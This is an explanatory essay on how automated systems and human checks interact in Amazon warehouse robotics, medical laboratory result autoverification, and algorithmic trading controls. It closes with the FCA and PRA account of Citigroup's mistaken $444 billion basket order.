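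Amazon described DeepFleet more ambitiously in its June 2025 announcement, as an AI system that would coordinate its robots and improve their travel time by 10%. In the example above, that would cut the trip from 100 seconds to 90. If the robots' routes stayed the same length, half of the congestion delay would have to be eliminated. The announcement doesn't describe a test behind the figure, and the research paper, published in August, still described routing as a future use. The 10% may have been a projection or a result from software the paper doesn't cover.

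Later news has not cleared this up. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, October 2025) listed DeepFleet among the advances behind Amazon's newer systems, including Blue Jay, which coordinated several robot arms. By February 2026, Amazon had added a note to that page saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, but this is a different ability from managing traffic. I would treat the 10% as a company claim until Amazon publishes a comparison of floors with and without DeepFleet.

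### How a robot arm picks a package

Robots can move a pod more easily than they can handle the items in it. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest for research teams, the best robot handled about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) estimates that a person doing a harder version of the task handles about 400 an hour with few errors.

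Amazon's Robin arm lifts packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and places them on mobile robots. Cameras record the pile, and software marks the outline of each package and estimates its height and how flat its surface is. The software then generates possible picks, each with a contact point, an angle and a choice of which of the eight suction cups to switch on. A learned model estimates each pick's probability of success, and the software ranks the picks accordingly. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes an earlier version of this ranking, which Amazon deployed at several sites. About 94% of the picks in the paper's evaluation data succeeded.

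In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) added a second model that adjusts a pick before the arm moves. To train it, they took 1,000 real picks, shifted each one slightly at random many times and recorded which direction raised the predicted success. The model learned to move the suction cups in that direction, for instance away from the edge of a package so that a third cup could grip.

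They tested the change on two million picks in test cells built to resemble Amazon's operations, half with the new model and half without.

| Outcome | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the package or dropped it | 2.23% | 1.80% |
| Found no feasible pick | 4.49% | 4.48% |
| Picked up several packages at once | 0.84% | 0.89% |

The adjustment prevented about 4,300 misses per million picks but added about 500 multiple picks. Li and colleagues suggest that a better grip also makes it easier to lift a neighbouring package by accident. Unsurprisingly, the other two kinds of failure didn't improve, because the scoring model had learned to predict only misses.

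### Stowing items in a crowded bin

Putting items away is harder still, because the robot has to find or make room among things that are already there. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does this in an Amazon warehouse. Cameras photograph the pod, and learned models estimate the shape and depth of each bin's contents behind the elastic bands that hold them in. The software matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 bins. One arm pulls the bands aside while another inserts the item, sometimes after pushing the existing contents to one side with a thin metal plank.

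The researchers had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3%, it failed harmlessly and kept hold of the item. The remaining 4.8% were defects. The robot dropped an item on the floor in 3.8% of attempts, damaged something in 0.2% and left some other problem, such as an item sticking out of its bin, in 0.8%. In March 2025, the robots averaged 224 items an hour and people on the same floor averaged 243.

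Simple inserts into free space worked 91% of the time and sweeps only 67%. To decide whether a risky attempt is worthwhile, the software can estimate its effect on the hourly rate:

expected rate = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + t₀)

Here p is the probability of success, N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time taken so far, and t₁ and t₀ are the times taken by a successful and a failed attempt. Suppose a robot has stowed 56 items in 15 minutes, a rate of 224 an hour. Using the average times from the deployment and assuming all failures are harmless, the expected rate would be 224.7 after a simple insert and 222.8 after a sweep. Sending the pod away without trying takes about six seconds and would bring the rate to 222.5, so the sweep is slightly better than that even though it fails a third of the time.

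The formula counts a failure only as lost time, but a broken item is a greater loss than a few seconds. Almost 10% of sweeps ended in a defect, compared with 3.6% of the simpler inserts. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare.

In the 100,000 attempts, the software ranked its options mainly by how often each type of movement had worked before. In a separate trial at one robot station, a learned model that estimated p for each item and bin raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. To collect training data for such a model, the software sometimes relaxed its safety margins or chose a movement at random, in up to 5% of cases. A movement that looked odd to someone watching might therefore have been part of this data collection.

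### When a person gets the item

Software can also use a confidence score to decide when the robot should leave an item to a person. For example, if a person needs 15 seconds to stow an item and 60 seconds to clean up after a robot drops one, the robot saves labour only if (1 − p) × 60 is less than 15, where p is its probability of success. So p must be above 0.75. A much lower threshold makes sense if most failures are harmless and the robot can try again.

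Amazon's stowing robot went ahead with a stow even when the elastic bands still overlapped the opening, because 60% of such attempts succeeded and the last step took only one to four seconds. However, incomplete separation of the bands was the leading cause of dropped items, and Hudson and colleagues were developing a model that would abort some of these attempts.

People handle many of the hard cases. Before a robot calculates any score, a worker checks each item for damage and removes unsuitable ones, such as liquids. One worker can supply three robots. Amazon designed the system for 80% of the items in the warehouse and leaves the rest to people. Items that the robot can't turn to the right angle can also go to human stowers. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for future robot factories, where a robot would retry a failed task and alert a human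 operator after repeated failures.

These arrangements work only if the robot detects that it has failed. Many of the stowing robot's drops had the same causes as its harmless failures, but its sensors didn't register the lack of space, so it kept pushing. This happened most often with thin or soft items. Item tracking recorded the drops afterwards, but people had to find the damage.

Newer robots rely more on general-purpose models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to Fortune (2026), the warehouse robotics company Nomagic has deployed one for paying customers and uses it for the most common of the unusual situations its robots encounter. That could reduce the number of cases that reach people, although the remaining ones would probably be harder. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes that a general AI model should plan the work, call on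 specialised skills and check the results. It cites an early evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without extra training, outperformed specially trained robot models on many benchmarks.

Success rates on simple tasks are now high, at least in the laboratory. The robot in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) succeeded in 97 of 100 pick-and-place trials, and an established competing model succeeded in 95, a difference that could be due to chance. Fitting a bag into a bin worked in only 8 of 20 trials. Even with a 97% success rate, a robot making 224 attempts an hour would fail about seven times an hour. A person looking after ten such robots could face more than one failure a minute if the robots couldn't recover by themselves.

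### The pace of work at the stations

The same software that sends pods to robot arms also sends them to people. A person at a station no longer walks the aisles looking for goods. The next pod arrives, a screen shows what to take or where there is room, and the system records how long the task took. At the stowing study's average of 243 items an hour, a person handles one about every 15 seconds. The software can affect the pace without setting a formal quota because it controls how soon the next pod arrives.

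Amazon has also been testing software that decides which jobs people should do. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, reports that it caused trouble with managers. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider investigation, some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off, in some cases because they thought their area needed more people than the software allowed. It also reports that internal documents said recommendations weren't enough and set enforcement as the goal for 2026. Amazon replied that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final decisions and that the documents reflected early planning.

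Whether robots make the work safer is disputed. Amazon says its robots reduce physical strain by taking over heavy lifting and repetitive tasks. In 2020 the investigative newsroom Reveal compared internal injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries, meaning those that required time off or lighter duties, was about 50% higher at the robotic sites. Reveal also reported that Amazon expected workers to pick up to 400 items an hour at robotic sites, compared with about 100 at older ones. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation and had earlier attributed its high injury rates to careful recording and to keeping injured people off work until they were ready to return.

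A simple comparison like Reveal's can't show that the robots caused the difference, because robotic warehouses may also be newer, larger or busier. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, compared Amazon sites more formally and found about 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more of the less severe kind. The two results may be compatible, because a strained shoulder that keeps someone off work for a week could count as serious in one study and not in the other. The pattern would make sense if robots removed some of the most dangerous work and left people repeating the same few movements faster.

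The link between speed and injuries is also disputed. A 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon said a second internal team had reviewed the analysis and found it flawed, and that the company's injury rates had improved since 2019. Fortune (2024) reported that more than 75% of Amazon's orders started at a site with robots, so even a small effect on injuries would involve many workers. The best test would be to change the pace at some stations but not others, without changing the robots. Amazon could do this more easily than any outside researcher.

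## How a medical laboratory analyses samples and releases results

Mayo Clinic's central laboratory tests about 8,000 specimens a day, according to Titus's (2022) report on a talk by the laboratory's co-director, Darci Block. Block estimated that the laboratory delivers one result per second around the clock, or roughly 11 results per specimen. Most of the work arrives between 7 a.m. and 2 p.m. on weekdays, so one person checking every result during those hours would have less than a second for each.

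### From a tube to a number

A nurse fills a tube with blood and attaches a barcode label, which links the tube to a patient and a list of tests. If she puts the label on another patient's tube, the laboratory will measure the blood correctly but report the results under the wrong name. When the tube arrives, a machine scans the barcode and spins the tube in a centrifuge, so the blood cells sink and leave a clear liquid on top. A track then carries the tube to one or more analysers.

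Machine-learning software can help even at this early stage. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a robot that sorts tubes and looks for faulty ones. Researchers ran 1,000 tubes through it five times, and it was 99.98% accurate, or one mistake in 5,000. However, the test used a fixed set of prepared faults, which may be easier to spot than those that occur in routine work. The robot handled about 311 tubes an hour, so it would need almost 26 hours to sort one day's specimens at Mayo.

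The analyser infers concentrations from other measurements. For potassium, it usually measures the voltage across a membrane that responds to potassium. In an ideal electrode at body temperature, the voltage changes by about 61.5 millivolts for every tenfold change in concentration, so a normal 4.2 millimoles per litre and a high 5.4 differ by less than 7 millivolts. The analyser converts the voltage into a concentration by comparing it with solutions of known strength. For many other tests, it adds a chemical and measures how much light the mixture absorbs, so the colour of the sample can affect the result.

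The result then goes to middleware, the software between the analysers and the laboratory's records. Autoverification usually happens there. A technologist at Mayo built the first version of the middleware for Mayo's laboratory in about 2000.

### A chain of filters

A result must pass every check in a series before the software releases it. The software confirms that recent quality-control samples came out right and that the analyser attached no warning, or flag, to the result. A flag might mean the probe hit a clot or drew up too little liquid.

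The analyser then checks sample quality by shining light through the liquid and calculating three indices: haemolysis (burst red cells), icterus (yellow bile pigment) and lipaemia (fat). Burst red cells spill their contents into the liquid, while pigment and fat interfere with the light that many tests rely on. Dodig, Čepelak and Dodig (2025), in *Are we ready to integrate advanced artificial intelligence models in clinical laboratory?*, call this optical measurement the gold standard for sample quality. Where staff still judge samples by eye, a trained model could judge them from photographs. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe one that was 97% accurate for haemolysis and lipaemia and 93% for icterus on 21,000 samples not in its training data.

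If a result is above the analyser's measuring range, the laboratory dilutes the sample and runs it again. A suspiciously low result may mean the analyser didn't get enough liquid. Block said Mayo prefers rules that give the technologist something to do, such as checking for a clot or repeating the test with a different volume. Holding a result for any other reason may only delay it.

A critical value is a result so far from normal that the patient may be in immediate danger. Even if the result is correct, a laboratory may hold it so that someone can confirm it and phone the ward.

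Other filters compare tests with each other. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't exceed the total. Mayo also checks the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, because an unusual gap suggests that one of the three is wrong. Some tubes contain a potassium salt that stops blood from clotting by binding its calcium. If a little of the salt gets into the wrong tube, potassium rises and calcium falls, and the two changes together are more suspicious than either alone. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built rules for a test of long-term blood sugar from 105,126 results, most of which came with a fasting glucose result for comparison.

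Mayo has also written rules for manual work. If a sample needed filtering before the test, the software holds the result until someone confirms that a technologist filtered it.

A laboratory can buy a ready-made set of rules, but CLSI's *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, a 2019 guideline from a standards body for medical laboratories, warns that such rules can be ineffective and even dangerous when the local instruments or patients differ from those the rules were written for. The choice of limits alone can greatly change the share of results the software releases. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, a study at a Turkish university hospital, compared three sets of limits. With the normal range as the limit, the software released 52% of iron results and 88% of results for ALT, a liver enzyme. With the 2nd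 and 98th percentiles of results as limits, it released 90% for iron and 92% for ALT.

A high release rate is weak evidence that a system is good. If a laboratory sets its limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its past results, about 96% of those results will pass the limit check, whether or not they were correct.

### Comparing a patient with themselves

The delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. The simplest version uses the percentage change:

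delta = 100 × (current result − previous result) ÷ previous result

The laboratory then needs to decide how large a change is suspicious. One common answer is the reference change value, or RCV, which is the change that measurement error and ordinary biology could explain:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²)

CVₐ is the analytical variation, or how much repeated measurements of one sample differ. CVᵢ is how much a healthy person's level varies from day to day. Both are percentages of the average. The formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary, and z determines how often the check raises an alarm by chance. With z = 1.96, this happens in 5% of comparisons for a patient whose health hasn't changed.

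Suppose potassium has a CVₐ of 1.5% and a CVᵢ of 4%, which gives an RCV of about 12%. If a patient's last result was 4.2, the software would hold a new result below about 3.7 or above about 4.7. It would therefore hold a result of 4.9, even though 4.9 is within the usual normal range.

Chance alarms become common when a patient has many tests. If a laboratory ran 11 independent tests on a stable patient with z = 1.96, at least one would fail the delta check 43% of the time. Raising z to 2.58 would reduce this to about 10%, but the potassium limit would widen to almost 16%. Treatment and other real changes in a hospital patient's condition can also alter results. A new patient has no previous result, so in the thyroid laboratory described earlier only the other filters apply.

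Some evidence suggests that delta checks cause a lot of unnecessary work. In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić compared fixed rules with the opinions of laboratory specialists on 246,579 past results. The rules passed 80.66% of them. The specialists thought that 45 results (0.02%) should not have passed and that the software had held 2,057 (0.83%) unnecessarily. The disagreements came mainly from the delta check and a check on the median of patients' results. The study's risk analysis gave all 45 wrong releases a score of zero, but at Mayo's pace of one result per second, the same rate would produce about 16 such releases a day.

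The main argument for delta checks is that they can catch swapped tubes. If a nurse labels one healthy person's blood with another's name, every result may be normal and pass all the other filters. Delta checks catch swaps better when they use a measurement that differs a lot between people but stays stable within each person. Potassium is a poor choice because most people have similar levels. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study of almost 800,000 samples in which the average size of red blood cells and the variation in their size were especially useful for finding swaps.

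Learned delta checks combine several such clues. Seok and colleagues trained models on results for tumour markers, substances that can indicate cancer, and tested them on 215,339 results from three other laboratories. The models detected simulated swaps better than the conventional formulas did, but their performance varied between laboratories. Real swaps are rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. If one tube in 1,000 contains the wrong person's blood, a model that catches 90% of swaps and wrongly flags 1% of good tubes produces about 11 false alarms for every swap it catches. In a study of mostly young patients, the share of alarms that would be correct ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the threshold.

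### Holding one result and releasing the rest

This example shows how the filters work together. A difficult blood draw bursts some of the red cells in a patient's sample, which has a haemolysis index of 350. The limits used here are illustrative, and each laboratory sets its own.

| Test | Previous result | New result | Haemolysis limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 139 | 1,000 | Released |
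| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 100 | Held |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 103 | 1,000 | Released |
| Bicarbonate (mmol/L) | 25 | 25 | 600 | Released |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 80 | 78 | 800 | Released |
| Glucose (mmol/L) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 1,000 | Released |

Red cells contain far more potassium than the liquid around them, so even a few burst cells can raise the measured level. The potassium result fails the haemolysis check, and its 29% rise also fails the delta check. The other results pass both checks and the anion gap is normal, at 11, so the software releases them and requests a new sample for potassium only. Titus describes the same procedure at Mayo.

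In this case the delta check alone would have been enough. But suppose the patient's true potassium had fallen to 3.1, low enough to need attention, and the burst cells had added 1.2. The analyser would report 4.3, a normal value almost identical to the last one, so only the haemolysis index would reveal the problem. The filter also depends on the message it receives, as Mayo found when a new analyser worded its haemolysis warning differently.

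For other tests, a fixed haemolysis limit can make a laboratory reject usable samples. AST is a liver enzyme that red cells also contain. If haemolysis adds 10 units to a true level of 25, the result is 40% too high. If the true level is 400, the same 10 units add only 2.5%, and a doctor would treat the patient the same way. Mayo therefore ran experiments and set a limit that rises with the AST concentration. The share of AST samples that staff rejected and had to collect again fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat collections in roughly a year.

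Any looser limit would have reduced repeat collections, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new limit was safe. The stronger justification is that Mayo based the limit on measured errors. Haemolysis falsely lowers measurements of troponin T, a marker of heart damage. Mayo allowed slightly more haemolysis at low troponin levels but kept a strict limit around the values doctors use to decide whether someone may be having a heart attack.

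### Training a model to release results

A learned system replaces some of these rules with a model that estimates the probability that a result needs human review. Its inputs can include all the results from the sample, the analyser's flags, measurements left out of the report, and the patient's age and sex. The model is trained to predict labels, which are usually past decisions by technologists or the findings of a manual check.

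The laboratory then chooses a threshold. If p is the probability that a result needs review, holding it makes sense when

p × cost of a wrong release > (1 − p) × cost of a needless hold

If a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a needless hold, the software should hold any result with p above about 5%. Nobody can measure this ratio very precisely, because it depends on the test and on what the doctor would do with the result.

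The Thai blood-count study shows how much the threshold matters. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol tested their models on 12,641 past samples, about 31% of which needed review under the study's criteria. They set the best model's threshold to catch either 95% or 97.5% of the samples that needed review. The counts below are approximate, calculated from their published percentages.

| System | Released | Released but needed review | Held without need |
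|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 4,409 (35%) | 432 | 4,756 |
| Model set to catch 95% | 7,308 (58%) | 194 | 1,619 |
| Model set to catch 97.5% | 6,118 (48%) | 97 | 2,712 |

The stricter threshold halves the number of wrong releases but adds about 1,100 needless holds, or 11 for each extra sample it catches. A laboratory should prefer it only if a wrong release is more than 11 times as bad as a needless hold. This is surely true when the wrong release misses a sign of leukaemia.

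Both versions of the model made fewer errors of both kinds than the existing rules, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The hospital's rules hold a sample if red cells make up less than 36% of the blood, while the study's criteria for review were mostly about white cells and didn't include this rule. Samples that needed no review averaged only 37% red cells, so this rule alone could account for many of the "needless" holds. The model also had no delta check, because its developers couldn't easily handle patients with missing earlier results.

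Tests in working laboratories are less common. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system that Zhu and colleagues built in 2025 from 6,382 biochemistry reports. In a double-blind operational test, it passed 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and the median time to produce a result fell from 89 minutes to 68. The false-negative rate is hard to compare with others because studies define the term differently. It would mean 62 in every 10,000 reports if it is a share of all reports, but far fewer if it is a share of faulty ones. Miler and colleagues use "false negative" for a good result that the software held.

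The largest live test here comes from Mayo's kidney-stone laboratory, which identifies what a stone is made of from the infrared light it absorbs. A second technician used to review every interpretation, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Improving quality and efficiency*. *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release Improves Quality, Efficiency, Cost-Effectiveness* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) covers the first six months with a machine-learning system, during which the laboratory analysed 44,830 stones. The software could interpret 92% of them and released the results for 45% of those, about 18,600 stones, without a second human review. More difficult stones went to a technologist.

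Incorrect results appeared to fall by 40% compared with the same months of the previous year, but other things may have changed between the two years. A laboratory that reviews fewer results may also discover fewer of its mistakes. The laboratory saved only $0.23 a stone, or about $10,000 over the six months.

A model that works in one laboratory may not work in another. In *Building the Model*, Yang, Rhoads and colleagues (2023) describe a single bilirubin test sample for which different types of analyser produced average results from 14.96 to 19.77 milligrams per decilitre. A model trained on the lower results could mistake an ordinary result from another analyser for a problem. The same could happen within one laboratory when it replaces an analyser.

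### When the labels are human habits

Technologists don't always agree on which results need attention. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes manual checking as subjective and heavily dependent on experience. In the Turkish study, seven reviewers, including doctors and technicians, checked 328 reports that the software had also assessed. Their agreement with the software ranged from 79% to 88%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most reports are fine. After correcting for this, the scores were only 0.39 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement.

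A model trained on one of these reviewers' decisions would learn that person's habits, good and bad. For example, a technologist may routinely release slightly high potassium results from the kidney ward because they are nearly always genuine. The model may learn to release them too, including one that is high only because the sample was haemolysed. If the laboratory then scores the model against the same technologist's decisions, it will count this mistake as correct.

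Labels based on a manual measurement can be wrong because the measurement itself has errors. In the Thai study, almost all the samples that needed review were labelled that way because the analyser's white-cell percentages differed too much from a manual count. For neutrophils, the most common white cell, the permitted difference was 5%. If 60% of a patient's white cells are neutrophils and a technologist counts 100 cells, chance alone will typically shift the result by about five percentage points, which is 8% of the true value. Some of these labels may therefore be due to chance variation in the manual count rather than an analyser error.

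In an experiment where people judged whether groups of faces looked sad, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that a model trained on slightly biased human judgements amplified the bias. People who then saw the model's answers became more biased themselves. A technologist who sees a model's suggestion before deciding is in a similar position, although the size of the effect may not carry over because checking a potassium result is quite different from judging faces.

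A similar problem has already complicated retraining in a clinical laboratory. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a 2026 study by Day and colleagues of a system in routine use. The system had influenced people's classifications, which then trained its next version and affected how well that version appeared to perform. Automatic release creates another gap, because nobody labels the results that the software releases. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend testing new versions on an independent set of cases that people have examined. Those people should probably not see the model's answer first, and the set should include some results that the software would have released.

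### Reading blood films, culture plates and tissue

Some laboratory results start as images. To examine a blood film, a technologist spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide, stains it and looks at the cells under a microscope. Digital systems photograph the cells, and a machine-learning model proposes a type for each one. In CellaVision's widely used system, a trained operator then confirms or corrects each proposal. This check matters most for rare cells. In the Thai study, only 358 of 63,201 samples contained blasts, very immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, so software that never reported a blast would still have been correct for about 99.4% of samples.

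Overall accuracy can hide this kind of weakness in other tests too. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a model that looks for M-protein, an abnormal antibody that can indicate a bone-marrow cancer, in the pattern that blood proteins form when an electric field separates them. The model was 99.1% accurate on 1,000 samples, but the other published figures imply that it missed seven of the about 69 samples that contained M-protein.

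To culture a sample, the laboratory spreads it on a plate of nutrient gel and waits for bacteria to grow. A camera photographs the plate, and software can separate plates with no growth from those that a microbiologist needs to read. Deciding which bacteria matter is harder, partly because laboratories interpret the same growth differently. Yang and colleagues cite microbiology as an example of this inconsistency and warn that a model can make errors on uncommon findings it hasn't learned to recognise. They list 13 example laboratory models, covering images and other data, ten of which had no external validation.

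The best-known results are for tissue slides. Wang and Li, in *Machine learning in pathology and clinical laboratory medicine*, cite a study of more than 44,000 slides from over 15,000 patients. Its model scored 0.991 for prostate cancer and 0.966 for breast cancer that had spread. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen slide with cancer above a randomly chosen slide without it. In controlled tests, such models often match or beat pathologists.

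Models trained to find cancer on one hospital's slides often perform worse on slides from other hospitals. Laboratories use different stains, scanners and image settings, and a model may have learned the look of its training slides along with the look of cancer. Training on slides from several hospitals helps, as does adjusting the colours to a common standard. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first software for finding cancer on prostate slides in 2021, as an aid for pathologists, who still make the diagnosis.

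CLSI's autoverification guideline excludes microbiology and tissue pathology. A laboratory that wanted to release a plate or slide reading without human review would therefore have less established guidance than it has for a potassium result.

### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have also tested language models on laboratory reports, mostly to explain results rather than to decide whether to release them. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cover several studies from 2026. Five models interpreted 120 real urine reports from patients with kidney disease, and several did well overall, but they sometimes invented information or misunderstood details specific to the analyser. On 200 tumour-marker reports, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1 differed noticeably in quality and in how often they invented information. Newer models have replaced all four and would probably do better.

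General models that can read images still seem to need improvement. The best of the five tested scored 78.5% on 177 images from laboratory proficiency tests, although it scored 92% on the urine images.

In a 2025 study by D'Urso and colleagues, a system based on Anthropic's Claude interpreted 100 reports from three Italian laboratories without a technical error. The researchers had instructed it not to offer a diagnosis, which made the task narrower and safer. With a sample of only 100 reports, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, or up to 240 faulty reports a day at a laboratory that issues 8,000.

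A more promising use may be finding errors that fixed rules miss, such as a blood sample diluted by fluid from a drip. GPT-4 did worse than trained staff at this in 2023, but a specialised model later found contaminated samples that routine checks had overlooked. A current language model might do much better, but a laboratory would have to test it on its own samples and repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, since the updated model could give a different answer for the same report.

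## Limits that act before a person can

A laboratory can hold a doubtful potassium result while a technologist checks it, but trading software and moving robots often act too fast for a person to check first. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which contains the EU's detailed rules for algorithmic trading firms, requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. In May 2021, a fault at Citigroup's London trading company sent orders for a single share to an exchange at about 600 a second, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks and investment firms. At that rate, 3,000 orders could go out before the alert had to appear, and hundreds more while a person read it.

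Robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. A warehouse robot driving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres while a technician notices someone in its path and reaches for the stop button. A single wrong laboratory result does harm more slowly, but an analyser that drifts out of adjustment affects every sample until someone notices, and autoverification may release those results in the meantime. All three fields therefore use automatic limits, which compare a measurement with a threshold and act without waiting for anyone to work out what went wrong.

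### Five checks on every order

EU rules require five pre-trade controls, which a firm's software applies before an order reaches the exchange. The examples below assume that the pension fund's algorithm was supposed to buy 300 shares at about €20.

| Control | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from a reference price | An offer to pay €200 a share |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | An order for 300,000 shares, worth €6 million |
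| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares | An order for 300,000 shares of a different company at €0.02, worth only €6,000 |
| Message limit | Too many new orders, changes and cancellations | A program that changes its price 1,000 times a second |
| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that runs too many times | A program that keeps buying 300 shares because it fails to record its purchases |

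Price collars have to limit how far the price can move over a period of time, as well as the price of each order. Suppose a collar rejects any order more than 2% above the last price. A faulty program that raises the price by 0.5% at a time would never break that limit, but after 20 steps the price would be over 10% higher.

The throttle is the only one of the five limits that switches off the whole trading system. After a preset number of repeats, the system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

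ESMA also expects firms to set value and volume limits on both parent and child orders, and to check the running total. In the last example in the table, every child order is for 300 shares, a normal size, so only the running total or the throttle would catch the fault. A firm can leave out a control that is irrelevant to its trading, but it must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

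### Why a trader can't override a hard block

A hard block stops an order outright. A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning, which the trader can override. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too.

According to ESMA, a block that a trader or the trading desk can override isn't a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders also may not get around the block by splitting an order into pieces that each fit under the limit. A trader who has just mistyped an order usually believes it is correct and is likely to treat the block as a nuisance. Colleagues on the same desk may be under the same pressure to get the trade done.

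A firm may exceptionally send an order that a hard block has stopped if its risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade. This adds some delay, but it means the decision is not left to the person who may have made a mistake.

ESMA recommends that soft blocks require the trader to do something active, such as entering the order details again. But a trader who has confused the number of units with the value in dollars could easily type the same number into the same wrong box, so asking for the total value would be a better test.

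### The exchange's own limits

Exchanges have to apply their own price collars and maximum order values and volumes rather than rely on their members' controls, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second.

A circuit breaker pauses or restricts trading when prices move too far. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% within about three minutes of the opening. The exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, the tenth time it had used a circuit breaker that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Soon after trading resumed, the exchange also restricted selling by computer programs, as Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech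 sell-offs* (2026) reports.

Korean investors were reacting to an overnight fall in US technology shares, so there was probably no faulty program to find. A circuit breaker responds the same way to bad news and to a software error, by giving people time to check their positions and decide what they are willing to pay.

A badly designed circuit breaker may make a fall worse, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. Investors selling ahead of the halts may have caused this, although share prices might have fallen sharply anyway.

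In 2025 ESMA proposed more detailed rules for circuit breakers. The law firm CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* summarises the main requirements, which include public disclosure and principles for calibrating the limits. Some bond-market participants objected that prices of rarely traded bonds can jump for good reasons, so a halt designed for shares could interrupt normal trading.

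### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A mistaken order at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 tested almost every kind of limit described so far. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the bank's London trading company, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through each system.

That morning, a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. The tool they could have built the basket with was unavailable, so they entered the order directly into the order management system. They typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

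The trader checked the size, but looked at a field that depended on a missing data feed. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The full list filled 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 warnings came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones, all in the same list. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it showed the value only as "cannot be found". The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the full list.

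The hard blocks still cancelled the 58 orders that were individually too large. A final pop-up then showed the remaining basket's value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
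| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The hard block on each order was set at $2 billion, which was far too high to be useful. The average order in the erroneous basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but London had none. A block at New York's level of $4 billion would have cancelled the entire basket.

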